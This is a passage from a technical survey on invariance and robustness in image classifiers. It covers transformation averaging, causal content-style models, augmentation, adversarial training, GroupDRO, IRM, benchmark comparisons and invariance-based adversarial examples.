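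Suppose a model labels a photograph of a cow correctly with probability 0.9 when it is upright, 0.5 when it lies on either side and 0.3 when it is upside down. The log losses are 0.11, 0.69, 0.69 and 1.20, which average 0.67. Averaging the model's predictions over the four positions gives "cow" a probability of 0.55 in each, for a loss of 0.60. That is much better than the original loss of 1.20 on the upside-down photograph, but much worse than the 0.11 on the upright one.

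If nearly all photographs in use are upright, averaging could therefore make the model worse on them. The problem disappears when $P$ produces every version of an input equally often, because then $R_g(F)$ is the same for every $g$ and the averaged model does at least as well on ordinary data too. Tissue slides under a microscope, unlike photographs of cows, come close to this condition because they have no natural way up.

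The derivation also requires a convex loss, so it doesn't apply to a plain count of mistakes, which isn't convex. Suppose there are two labels and three rotations, and the model gives the correct label probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1. It is right about two of the three versions, but the average is 0.43, so the averaged model is wrong about all of them. We can avoid this by picking $g$ uniformly at random from $G$ and answering $f(gx)$. The chance of a mistake under any transformation then equals the original model's average error rate over the group. However, two runs on the same photograph may give different answers.

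A more basic objection is that few transformations preserve the meaning of every input. For example, a perfect classifier of handwritten digits might average its outputs over rotations of 0 and 180 degrees. A 6 rotated by 180 degrees looks like a 9, so the labels 6 and 9 each get a probability of 0.5. The same happens for a 9. If the ten digits are equally common, the error rate rises from 0 to 10%.

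Restricting the list to small rotations doesn't fully solve this. A 15-degree turn leaves a 6 legible, but twelve of them turn it into a 9, so any group that contains the 15-degree turn also contains the 180-degree turn. A digit model should therefore be invariant to small turns only when the digit is roughly upright. Blurring also fails to form a group, in this case because it can't be exactly reversed. Jensen's inequality still applies when a model's outputs are averaged over several degrees of blur, but the averaged model is no longer exactly invariant.

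Sometimes the correct answer changes predictably when the input is transformed. Flipping a photograph from left to right doesn't change which animal it shows, but it reverses the direction the animal faces. A model is equivariant to a transformation if its output changes in the corresponding way. Invariance is the special case in which the output stays the same.

### Fewer training examples

An invariant model may also need less data, because it doesn't have to learn from examples that all versions of an input share an answer. Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, calculate the benefit exactly for squared error. They assume that $P$ produces all versions of an input equally often, that the true relationship $f^*$ is invariant, and that $y = f^*(x) + \xi$, where the noise $\xi$ has mean zero and is independent of $x$. Let $F^{\perp} =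 F - \bar F$ be the part of the model that averaging removes. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y - F(x))^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[(y - \bar F(x))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[F^{\perp}(x)^2\big].$$

To see why, we can write $y - F$ as $(y - \bar F) - F^{\perp}$ and expand the square. The cross term vanishes because it contains the product of $f^* - \bar F$, which is the same for all versions of an input, and $F^{\perp}$, which averages to zero over them. Averaging therefore strictly reduces the error of any model that isn't already invariant, whereas Jensen's inequality guaranteed only that the error would not rise. This result supports test-time augmentation, the common practice of averaging a trained model's outputs over random transformed copies of each input.

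For linear regression, Elesedy and Zaidi also show how the benefit depends on the number of examples. With $d$ independent, normally distributed inputs of equal variance, noise variance $\sigma^2$ and $n > d + 1$ examples, averaging the least-squares solution lowers its expected error by

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{\dim A}{n - d - 1},$$

where $\dim A$ counts the dimensions of linear models that the invariance rules out. Let $d = 100$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$. If the order of the inputs doesn't matter, all 100 weights must be equal and $\dim A = 99$. If only the sign of one input doesn't matter, one weight must be zero and $\dim A = 1$. With 201 examples, ordinary least squares has an expected error of 1.00 above the noise. Averaging removes 0.99 of this in the first case and 0.01 in the second. With 1,101 examples, the first benefit shrinks to 0.099, since the data have by then taught the model most of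 the invariance. Neural networks aren't linear, so these numbers only illustrate the pattern.

Shao, Montasser and Blum (2022), in *A Theory of PAC Learnability under Transformation Invariances*, study classification with two labels. The standard theory measures the flexibility of a class of rules by its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible combination. If some rule in the class is perfect, the number of examples needed to reach an error of $\varepsilon$ is roughly the VC dimension divided by $\varepsilon$. If $k$ images each appear in $n$ rotations, a class that can label all $nk$ pictures in any way has a VC dimension of $nk$ on those pictures. But if all rotations of an image share a label, there are only $k$ labels to learn. For 1,000 images in four rotations, the relevant dimension falls from 4,000 to 1,000.

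Shao and colleagues also prove that, for any class of rules, one can construct a group of transformations that lets a learner who knows the group learn from few examples but gives no benefit to one who doesn't. So ordinary training can't be relied on to find the invariance by itself. Data augmentation, which adds transformed copies of the training examples to the training set, exploits the invariance only partly.

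One example uses the integers from $-2d$ to $2d$, without zero, and assumes that changing a number's sign doesn't change its label. Each rule in the class gives label 1 to exactly $d$ of the positive numbers and label 0 to everything else. Every rule gives $-5$ the label 0, so by the assumption 5 must also have label 0. The same holds for any number that the data can contain, so a learner that applies the invariance to the test input needs no training examples. A learner that uses data augmentation still has to pick a rule from the class, and that rule gives label 1 to $d$ positive numbers that weren't in the training data, many of them wrongly.

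Augmentation can even do harm. Suppose land birds always appear on land and water birds always on water, and a model can learn only two rules. One labels pictures with a water background "water bird" and the rest "land bird", and the other does the reverse. Ordinary training needs only one labelled photograph to choose the first rule, which makes no mistakes on data of this kind. If we add copies with swapped backgrounds, each rule is right about exactly half of the enlarged training set, so training has no basis for choosing between them. The number of examples needed with augmentation then grows with the number of distinct photographs. The example is extreme, because neither rule uses the bird itself, and the first rule would be wrong about every picture with a swapped background. But it shows that forcing a model to ignore the background can reduce accuracy when the background is a reliable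 clue.

### Content, style and the cost of ignoring style

A causal model helps to explain when that cost arises. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes the usual version. Content variables $C$, such as the animal's shape, and style variables $S$, such as the background, together produce the image $X$, but only the content affects the label:

$$X \sim p(x \mid s, c), \qquad Y \sim p(y \mid c).$$

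Content and style may still be correlated because an unobserved cause affects both. For example, photos taken on farms often show both cows and green fields.

An intervention on style, written $do(S = s)$, sets the style from outside and so breaks its link with the farm. Moving the cow to a beach is one. *Representation Learning via Invariant Causal Mechanisms* (2020), which proposes a training method based on this model, uses the fact that such interventions leave the relation between content and label unchanged:

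$$P(Y \mid C = c,\, do(S = s)) = P(Y \mid C = c).$$

They don't change how common each kind of content is either. A rule $h$ that uses only content therefore has the error

$$\sum_c P(c)\,\Pr\big(h(c) \neq Y \mid C = c\big)$$

whatever $s$ is. A rule that relies on green backgrounds can fail as soon as someone moves the cows.

In this model, ignoring style doesn't reduce accuracy if the content is fully visible, because style then adds no information about the label. It can reduce accuracy when the picture hides some of the content. If an animal appears only as a dim silhouette, for example, a green field makes "cow" more likely. Shao and colleagues raise a similar difficulty with a fuzzy image that is equally likely to show a car or a tree. It is unclear whether the two would still be equally likely after a rotation, since the image's orientation might itself be a clue.

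Ignoring style can also lower accuracy when the label affects the style, as in the coloured digits. Colour alone predicts the label correctly for about 85% of the pooled training data but only 10% of the test set, while shape does so for about 75% of both. Suppose a share $q$ of future images resembles that test set and the rest resembles the training data. Colour would then have an expected accuracy of $85 - 75q$ per cent, and shape would be the better choice once $q$ exceeds about 13%. Whether a model should ignore style therefore depends on how likely the shift is and how much harm the resulting errors would do.

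Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, makes the stronger claim that any predictor that uses spurious features has an excessive error in its worst environment, while causal features suffice in every environment. This claim needs the assumption that some environment weakens or reverses the relation between a spurious feature and the label enough to matter. His short proof treats every change in that relation as a source of extra error, but a change can also make the feature more reliable. If the two training sets of coloured digits were the only environments, colour would be right at least 80% of the time and would beat shape even in the worse of the two.

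We can also demand too much invariance. *Invariant Causal Mechanisms through Distribution Matching* (2022) calls a representation invariant to a variable, such as the place where a picture was taken, only if that variable has no causal effect on it, and warns that such strong invariance may reduce performance. In camera-trap pictures, for example, the location affects which species walk past, so a representation that records the species correctly would fail this definition. We want a model to give the same answer for the same animal in different places, which is compatible with different places having different animals.

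### When a model can separate content from style

The causal argument helps only if a model can extract the content from the pixels. Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, prove that this is possible without labels under certain conditions. The learner sees pairs of pictures, $x$ and an altered version $\tilde x$. Content may influence style, but style may not influence content. The main assumptions are:

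- Continuous hidden variables $(c, s)$ produce each picture through a smooth function with a smooth inverse, so the picture loses no information about them.
- Essentially every combination of content and style has a positive probability density.
- The alteration never changes $c$.
- Every style variable has some chance of changing, and its new value can be anything close to the old one.
- The learner knows how many content variables there are.

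The learner then trains a network $g$, with one output between 0 and 1 for each content variable, to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|g(x) - g(\tilde x)\big\|^2 - H(g(x)),$$

where $H$ is the entropy, a measure of how widely the outputs spread. The first term penalises $g$ for recording anything that differs between the two pictures. The second penalises it for discarding anything else, since otherwise $g$ could give every picture the same output. With unlimited data and perfect optimisation, $g(x)$ contains all the information about content and depends on nothing else. *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability* (2023) extends the result to larger sets of views, each of which may show only some of the hidden variables. The network then recovers the variables that all the views in a set share.

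Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested the theory on computer-generated pictures of seven kinds of object, including a cow, a horse and a teapot. When they re-rendered an object with a new position, rotation or colour, the learned representation identified its class perfectly. Ordinary image edits gave mixed results. With small random crops alone, the score for object class was 0.14, about chance for seven classes, although the representation recorded the background colour almost perfectly. The network had apparently learned to match two crops of a picture by their background. Colour distortion alone gave a score of 0.42. Small crops and colour distortion together gave 1.00, because the network could no longer rely on background colour or position to match the pictures. The edits used in practice change several properties at once and can create pictures that no scene would produce, so they break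 some of the theorem's assumptions.

The theorem defines content as whatever the alterations leave unchanged. Even when all the assumptions hold, this content depends on which alterations the developer chooses, and it need not match the meaning. If a developer includes 180-degree rotations, the network will learn to treat a 6 and a 9 as the same thing. Von Kügelgen and colleagues urge particular care in medical imaging, where an edit that seems harmless might remove a sign of disease.

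### Ignoring style without erasing it

A model can give invariant answers without having an invariant representation. Suppose it first computes an embedding $\varphi(x)$, a list of numbers that summarises the picture, and then applies a classifier $w$. Its answer is invariant if

$$w(\varphi(gx)) = w(\varphi(x)),$$

which doesn't require $\varphi(gx) = \varphi(x)$. If the embedding has one number for shape and another for brightness, the classifier can simply give brightness a weight of zero.

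Rashtchian, Herrmann and colleagues (2023), in *Substance or Style*, tested whether six widely used kinds of image embedding retain information about how a picture has been altered. They applied 30 transformations, including blurs, colour changes and artistic styles, to photographs from ImageNet. They then trained a small network on each frozen embedding to identify which transformation, if any, a picture had undergone. These networks were right 93% to 98% of the time, compared with about 3% for guessing. Accuracy was 93% even for SimCLR, a method that trains a network to give similar outputs for cropped, recoloured and blurred versions of a picture. A later layer of SimCLR, which developers usually discard after training, contained less of this information.

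Rashtchian and colleagues also trained small networks to predict both the object and the transformation. The accuracy of these networks on objects differed from that of networks trained to predict only the object by at most 0.13 percentage points on the original pictures and 0.28 on the transformed ones. Learning to predict the transformation therefore did little or no harm to object recognition, and it can be useful. For instance, a content filter may need to recognise a forbidden picture and also detect that someone has altered it to evade the filter.

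They conclude that robustness to domain shift "is not due to invariance". This seems right about the embeddings, but their results don't show that invariant answers are unimportant. With the embedding from CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, accuracy on objects fell from 85% for the original pictures to 72% for the transformed ones. Many answers therefore changed when they shouldn't have, at least where people could still recognise the object.

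Later evidence suggests that style information left in an embedding can matter when no trained classifier filters it out. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, found that the similarity between two pictures' embeddings depends partly on how the pictures were compressed and which camera model took them. An image search that ranks pictures by this similarity can therefore favour those from the same kind of camera over those with the same content. Developers who use embeddings this way have more reason to remove style from the representation itself.

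## How models are trained to ignore such changes

ERM uses the training data to find network weights $w$ that approximately solve

$$\min_w\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(x,y;w)\big].$$

This objective doesn't specify which properties of an input the network should ignore, so a developer who knows something about them has to add that information. The methods below are ordered roughly from those that need an exact formula for the change to those that need only a record of where each training example came from.

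### Symmetry built into the network

If the changes form a group, such as rotations by multiples of 90 degrees, a developer can design a network whose output stays the same under those changes, whatever its weights are. Training then minimises the same loss as ERM, but only over functions with $f(gx) = f(x)$ for every change $g$ in the group.

Convolutional networks already do something similar for shifts. They apply one small filter at every position in the image, so moving a cow three pixels to the right moves the filter's responses three pixels to the right. If the network keeps only the largest response, the result no longer depends on where the cow stands, apart from effects at the edges. A group convolution also applies the filter in all four orientations. If $r(x)$ is a filter's response, the network can compute

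$$\max_{g \in G}\, r(gx),$$

which a rotation of $x$ cannot change, because it only reorders the four responses. Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, cite evidence that networks designed around rotation are much less vulnerable to attacks that use geometric changes.

This kind of invariance is exact, even for inputs unlike anything in the training data. However, it requires a formula with the right algebraic structure, and nobody has one for snowfall. It also applies to every input, so it makes 6s and 9s hard to tell apart, as averaging over rotations does.

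### Altered copies of the training data

Data augmentation requires only a program that carries out the change, which needn't be reversible. The objective is

$$\min_w\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\;\mathbb{E}_{T}\big[\ell(T(x),y;w)\big].$$

At each step, the training program draws an example and a random alteration $T$, applies $T$ to the example, keeps the original label and updates the weights. This method assumes that the label is still correct after the alteration.

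Volpi and Murino tested whether choosing the alterations less randomly helps. Their procedure starts with a list containing only "no change". In the digit experiments, after every 10,000 training steps, a search finds the combination of colour and contrast adjustments that lowers the current network's accuracy the most, and adds it to the list. Training then continues with alterations drawn from the longer list. The table gives percentage accuracy for the version that uses an evolutionary search.

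| Test | ERM | Random adjustments | Searched adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary test images | 99.3 | 99.3 | 99.3 |
| MNIST, most damaging adjustments found | 12.2 | 92.7 | 97.7 |
| Street-view house numbers, after training on MNIST | 36.5 | 39.5 | 48.9 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, most damaging adjustments found | 56.5 | 86.2 | 91.3 |
| STL photographs, after training on CIFAR-10 | 46.6 | 50.3 | 53.4 |

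The large gains came on the kinds of adjustment used in training. On data from other sources, augmentation still beat ERM, but by much less, and the best digit network misclassified about half of the house numbers.

### A penalty for inconsistent answers

Augmentation treats an altered picture as one more labelled example. A consistency penalty instead compares the network's outputs for the two versions directly:

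$$\min_w\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\ell(x,y;w) + \lambda\, D\big(F_w(x),\,F_w(T(x))\big)\Big],$$

where $D$ measures the distance between two outputs and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The second term contains no label, so unlabelled pictures can contribute to it. As in von Kügelgen and colleagues' method, this term alone would allow the network to give every picture the same output, and a large $\lambda$ pushes it in that direction.

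Contrastive losses remove this easy solution. Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026), in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, use one to teach a network to ignore backgrounds. One model finds the object in a photograph, another traces its outline, and an image generator repaints everything outside the outline to match a prompt such as "lake" or "forest". They make four such versions of each training photograph. During training, each batch contains two versions of each of $B$ objects, and the loss is

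$$-\frac{1}{2B}\sum_{m=1}^{2B} \ln \frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(z_m, z_{p(m)})/\tau\big)}{\sum_{n \neq m}\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(z_m, z_n)/\tau\big)}.$$

Here $z_m$ is the network's summary of picture $m$, $p(m)$ is the other picture of the same object, $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine of the angle between two summaries, and $\tau$ is a constant, set to 0.2. Each term is the log loss for picking out the matching picture from among the other $2B-1$ pictures. If the network gave every picture the same summary, it would do no better than chance, and the loss would be $\ln(2B-1)$, about 4.8 for 64 objects.

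The loss treats every other picture in the batch as a wrong match, including other birds of the same species, so it pushes apart some pictures that should share a label. If the outline cuts off a bird's bill in the repainted pictures, the network may learn to ignore bills. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their results are sensitive to the quality and diversity of the generated images.

### Adversarial training

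In adversarial training, the developer specifies a set of permitted changes and trains the network on the worst of them. For pixel noise, the objective is

$$\min_w\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} \ell(x+\delta,\,y;\,w)\Big].$$

Training alternates between two steps. The program first holds the weights fixed and repeatedly changes $\delta$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, shrinking it back to the limit $\varepsilon$ whenever it exceeds it. After a few rounds, the program updates the weights to lower the loss on the altered image. The search for $\delta$ rarely finds the exact maximum of a neural network's loss, so the trained network is robust to the attacks that the search can find and perhaps not to others.

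A linear classifier shows why the inner problem matters. Let the label be $+1$ or $-1$ and the score be $w \cdot x$, so that the answer is right when $y\,(w \cdot x)$ is positive. If the attacker can change each pixel by up to $\varepsilon$, the worst change lowers this quantity by

$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|.$$

With 10,000 pixels, weights of size 0.01 and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the score moves by 1, although no pixel changes by more than 0.01. Adversarial training therefore favours classifiers whose weights have a small total size.

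Robustness to pixel noise doesn't reliably carry over to other changes. Robey and colleagues ran nine tests in which conditions such as background colour, brightness or snow differed between training and test images. Adversarially trained networks did worse than ERM in eight of them. On handwritten letters whose background changed from blue to red, for example, they scored 49.3%, compared with 63.5% for ERM. Using a larger $\varepsilon$ isn't a safe remedy, because it can teach the network to ignore real changes in content.

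### Transformations learned from data

Robey and colleagues keep the min-max objective but replace the added noise with a function $G(x, \delta)$ that changes the image in a realistic way:

$$\min_w\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \ell(G(x,\delta),\,y;\,w)\Big].$$

Setting $G(x,\delta) = x + \delta$ gives ordinary adversarial training. For snow, they learn $G$ from two piles of unlabelled pictures, say street signs in clear weather (distribution $P_A$) and in snow ($P_B$). The piles needn't show the same signs. They choose the parameters $\theta$ of $G$ to solve

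$$\min_\theta\; d\big(P_B,\; \text{distribution of } G_\theta(x,\delta)\big), \qquad x \sim P_A,\ \ \delta \text{ random},$$

where $d$ is a distance between distributions. In practice, they use an existing image-translation system that splits a picture into content and conditions, then redraws it with new conditions. The vector $\delta$ has at most eight numbers in most of their experiments, whereas pixel noise on a typical ImageNet photograph has 150,528, so the worst case is much easier to search for.

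They then train the classifier on the most damaging of several random values of $\delta$, on a value found by gradient search, or on all the random values. Their claim that random sampling worked better in almost all cases is overstated, because gradient search beat both random methods in five of the 16 comparisons that include all three.

In the street-sign experiments, the test pictures had more severe conditions than those used to learn $G$. At the highest severity, the new method raised accuracy over ERM from 60.9% to 70.7% for snow and from 47.5% to 70.1% for haze. ERM was trained with labelled pictures at moderate severity, while the new method had those pictures without labels. On 50 classes from ImageNet, the learned transformations raised accuracy over ERM for all five corruptions tested, for instance from 16.3% to 36.0% for frost. The comparison with AugMix, a standard augmentation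 method, is less useful because AugMix scored about 1% or less on three of the corruptions, below the 2% expected from guessing, which suggests that something went wrong with that baseline.

The method's main weakness is that matching $P_B$ doesn't guarantee that $G$ preserves the label. If stop signs and yield signs are equally common, a function that turns every clear stop sign into a snowy yield sign, and vice versa, could match $P_B$ perfectly. The translation system is designed to keep the content, but Robey and colleagues acknowledge that they have no guarantee it does. Classifiers they trained with unfinished versions of $G$ were less accurate, and with a version that produced random noise, accuracy was about the same as for ERM.

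### Training for the worst group

Sometimes a developer has no way to produce altered inputs but can say which groups the training data contain. One can then train for the worst case over distributions instead of over changes to each picture. Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, write this general objective as

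$$\min_w\; \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(x,y;w)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{Q}$ is a set of distributions that might occur in use. A common choice is every distribution within some distance of the training data, but Kim and colleagues point out that this suits changes in the mix of subgroups badly.

For example, suppose 5% of training photographs show a bird over an unusual background, and 50% of those seen in use do. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.45. If $\mathcal{Q}$ contains every distribution within that distance of the training distribution, it includes ones that move 45% of the probability onto pictures a given classifier gets wrong. A classifier with error rate $e$ on the training distribution then has a worst-case error of $e + 0.45$, up to a maximum of 1. If we measure error by counting mistakes, the classifier that minimises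 $e$ also minimises this worst case, so minimising it gives the same result as ERM.

Group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO) restricts $\mathcal{Q}$ to mixtures of known groups. For birds, the groups could be the four combinations of species type and background. The objective is

$$\min_w\; \max_{q}\; \sum_g q_g L_g(w),$$

where $L_g$ is the average loss in group $g$ and the weights $q_g$ are non-negative and add up to 1. The maximum puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss. To avoid sudden jumps, the algorithm changes the weights gradually, using

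$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_{g'} q_{g'}\, e^{\eta L_{g'}}}.$$

If two groups start with equal weights and their losses stay at 1.2 and 0.2, then with $\eta = 0.01$ their weights after 100 steps are 0.73 and 0.27. GroupDRO needs a group label for every training example. It protects only against new mixtures of the groups it was given, and so not against an image of a bird in a car park, which belongs to none of the four groups.

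Yadav and colleagues use GroupDRO to finish training their network that ignores backgrounds. Their main test is Waterbirds, a benchmark in which most water birds appear over water and most land birds over land. MetaShift and NICO++ also test recognition of familiar objects in unusual contexts. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| | Waterbirds | MetaShift | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|
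| ERM | 70.8 | 61.3 | 74.9 |
| GroupDRO alone | 91.6 | 67.1 | 76.1 |
| Best rival method | 92.4 | 78.3 | 87.3 |
| Repainted backgrounds, contrastive loss and GroupDRO | 92.5 | 81.7 | 87.4 |

The full method beats ERM by 12 to 22 percentage points. On Waterbirds and NICO++, it beats the best competing method by only 0.1 points, well within the variation between runs. When Yadav and colleagues skipped the contrastive loss and used the repainted pictures as training data for GroupDRO, the worst-group score on Waterbirds fell to 89.6%, lower than with GroupDRO alone. So the repainted pictures by themselves did not account for the gain.

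### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed along with the coloured digits, needs only training data sorted by environment. The developer doesn't have to say what differs between the environments. The network consists of a representation $\Phi$ and a classifier $w$ on top of it, and the objective is

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\; \sum_e R_e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{w'} R_e(w' \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e,$$

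where $R_e$ is the average loss in environment $e$. The same classifier must therefore be the best possible one in every environment.

The coloured digits show how this constraint excludes a spurious feature. If the label, the colour and the shape group are each coded as $+1$ or $-1$, and a single number $w$ multiplies the chosen feature, then the best $w$ under squared loss is the chance that the feature agrees with the label minus the chance that it disagrees. For colour, this is $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$ in the first training set and $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$ in the second. No single $w$ is best in both, so colour violates the constraint. Shape satisfies it because the best $w$ is 0.5 in both sets.

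If colour agreed with the label 90% of the time in both training sets, the best multiplier would be 0.8 in each. Colour would then satisfy the constraint, and IRM would select it because it predicts the label better. The constraint is also hard to impose exactly because each environment adds its own minimisation problem. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace it with a penalty that is large when changing $w$ would quickly reduce the loss in some environment.

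### Whether these methods beat ERM

By 2020, researchers had published dozens of algorithms for domain generalisation, in which a model trains on several domains, such as photographs and cartoons, and is tested on another. Most papers reported an improvement over empirical risk minimisation (ERM), but they used different data, networks and ways of choosing settings. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a common testbed for comparing the algorithms fairly.

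They paid particular attention to how researchers choose settings such as the learning rate or the weight of a penalty. The usual approach is to try several and keep the one that does best on held-out data, but here nobody is supposed to have data from the test domain. Papers that didn't explain their choice might have used the test data. DomainBed compares three rules:

- Choose the settings with the best accuracy on held-out data from the training domains, which assumes that the test domain is similar.
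- Leave out each training domain in turn, and choose the settings that do best on the missing one.
- Choose by accuracy on the test domain, with only 20 tries. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider this a valid benchmark, but include it for comparison.

The first version covered seven image data sets and nine algorithms, including ERM, GroupDRO and IRM. Most of the other six try to make the network's features similar across domains. For each algorithm and test domain, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random settings, and they repeated the study three times. In total, they trained 45,900 networks. They concluded that carefully implemented ERM matched or beat the state of the art on all the data sets.

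ERM also beat the best earlier published averages on four standard benchmarks: 98.0% against 97.2% on rotated digits, 85.7% against 84.5% on PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches), 77.4% against 75.9% on VLCS and 67.5% against 65.5% on Office-Home. These comparisons somewhat overstate ERM's advantage because, for the photographic data sets, DomainBed used a larger network than most earlier work on PACS and VLCS and trained it on randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured pictures. Since ERM here includes this data augmentation, the result is evidence against the more elaborate algorithms but not against training a network to ignore specified changes. Some critics also attribute ERM's success to badly specified benchmarks.

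Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, asked the same question about models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They compared ERM with eight specialised methods on six data sets. All methods used the same data splits and the same rule for choosing settings, based on held-out data from the training domains. For each method, they tried the default settings and ten random alternatives, then retrained the best choice with two more random seeds. They trained 7,402 networks in total. The table shows average accuracy in per cent. The last column is for a network trained on the test domain itself, as an estimate of what is achievable.

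| Task and inputs | ERM | Best specialised method | Trained on test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions (video, sound) | 59.8 | 64.9 (MBCD) | 71.1 |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoon figures (video, sound) | 68.9 | 71.0 (MOOSA) | 92.8 |
| Motor faults (vibration, sound) | 69.9 | 78.2 (MOOSA) | 99.9 |
| Sentiment (video, sound, text) | 65.6 | 66.6 (MOOSA) | 75.2 |

Dong and colleagues describe the improvements over ERM as marginal, which is fair for sentiment but not for motor faults, where the lead is more than 8 points. They also stress that no method is best everywhere. For example, MBCD is the best on kitchen actions with video and sound but comes last on motor faults, below ERM. But a developer only needs a method that reliably beats ERM. MOOSA, which gives the network extra puzzles such as predicting one kind of input from another, has a higher average accuracy than ERM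 in all ten combinations of task and inputs, by 1.0 to 8.3 points. Two other methods, CMRF and JAT, also beat ERM in all ten, though sometimes by less than a point. These results are more favourable to specialised methods than DomainBed's were.

The gains don't carry over to every kind of change. When Dong and colleagues blurred the test videos of humans, animals and cartoon figures, every method lost between 8 and 13 points, and SimMMDG fell from second place to seventh. Large pretrained models improved accuracy more than any training objective did, but only on some data. A version of CLIP with no training on this task scored 91.1% on the clean videos, 20 points above the best specialised method. On kitchen actions, the best pretrained model reached only 39.7%, far below ERM.

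### When a spurious feature can be discarded

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, offer a theoretical reason for such mixed results. They study a simple linear model with $d$ dimensions of input. In $k$ of them, the features have the same relation to the label in every environment. The other $d-k$ are spurious, and in environment $e$ they follow

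$$X_{\mathrm{sp}} = \mu_e Y + \text{noise},$$

where the vector $\mu_e$ says how strongly each spurious feature tracks the label. If $\mu_e$ is the same in every environment, no amount of data can identify the stable features. This is the case of two digit sets with equally reliable colours.

More generally, the environments have to differ in enough directions. Zhou and colleagues prove that, apart from exceptional coincidences, the stable features are identifiable if the differences $\mu_e - \mu_{e'}$ span all $d-k$ spurious dimensions, which takes at least $d-k+1$ environments. Two are enough for a single spurious feature such as colour, but ten would require eleven. The photographic data sets in DomainBed have three to five training domains, and photographs can surely differ in more than four irrelevant ways. This makes IRM's disappointing results on them less surprising, although it doesn't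 prove that IRM must fail there, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

Even identifiable features may take many examples to find. Under further assumptions, the number needed from each environment is proportional to

$$\frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal{E}|\,\gamma^2},$$

where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of environments and $\gamma$ measures how much the spurious features differ between them. If we multiply by $|\mathcal{E}|$ to get the total number of examples, the number of environments cancels out. Adding more environments of the same kind therefore doesn't reduce the total, whereas doubling $\gamma$ cuts it to a quarter.

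Computing time can be another obstacle. Zhou and colleagues construct problems that an exhaustive search can solve with a moderate amount of data but no fast algorithm can, provided that a related search problem is as hard as they assume. In their artificial tests, which involved finding four stable features among 20, exhaustive search needed up to 27 times fewer examples than the best fast method. It had only 4,845 combinations to check, but finding four features among 1,000 would involve about 41 billion. The result concerns the worst case, and some problems are much easier. If each spurious feature's correlation with the label changes visibly between environments while those of the stable features stay the same, checking the features one at a time is enough.

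They also trained networks on the coloured digits, on celebrity faces where hair colour correlates with gender, and on Waterbirds. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Data | ERM | IRM | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, environments alike | 54 | 61 | not reported |
| Coloured digits, environments very different | 76 | 84 | not reported |
| Faces, strong shared bias | 76 | 82 | 85 |
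| Faces, no shared bias | 89 | 90 | 91 |
| Waterbirds, strong shared bias | 68 | 74 | 79 |
| Waterbirds, no shared bias | 84 | 86 | 87 |

Zhou and colleagues take these results as support for the importance of diversity, but the evidence is mixed. On the digits, IRM's lead over ERM is 7 points when the environments are alike and 8 when they are very different. The theory gives no reason to expect a lead when the environments are alike, so at least some of it probably has a cause other than diversity. On the faces and birds, the "diverse" condition removes the shared bias, which makes the task easier for every method. On Waterbirds, switching from ERM to GroupDRO on the biased data raised worst-group accuracy by 11 points, while keeping ERM and removing the bias raised it by 16.

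## Failures when the meaning does change

A network that has learned to ignore harmless changes may also ignore changes that matter. Replacing a cow with a camel, for example, should change the network's label, and replacing it with a tapir should lead the network to give no label if it has no class for tapirs. Researchers have mostly studied these cases separately, the first in work on adversarial examples and the second in work on OOD detection.

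### New content, identical output

Jacobsen and colleagues call $x^*$ an invariance-based adversarial example of $x$ if

$$G(x^*) = G(x) \quad \text{but} \quad O(x^*) \neq O(x),$$

where $G$ is the model's final answer or the output of some earlier stage of its computation. In a perturbation-based adversarial example, which is the more familiar type, the model's answer changes to a wrong one.

To find invariance-based examples, they built a network $F$ that turns an image into an equally long list of numbers and can be run exactly in reverse. One part of the list, $z_s$, contains a score for each class. The classifier ignores the rest, $z_n$. They then took the class scores from one image, $x$, and the ignored numbers from another, $x'$, and ran the network backwards:

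$$x^* = F^{-1}\big(z_s(x),\, z_n(x')\big).$$

The new image has exactly the same class scores as $x$. Reversibility guarantees that such an image exists, but not that it looks like anything in particular. In practice it looked much like $x'$, so a picture of one object could have the class probabilities of a completely different one. The network was about as accurate as others of its time, misclassifying 29.5% of ImageNet validation images, compared with 30.4% for ResNet-18, a standard network. A gradient search also produced such images for an ordinary network, although their scores matched only approximately.

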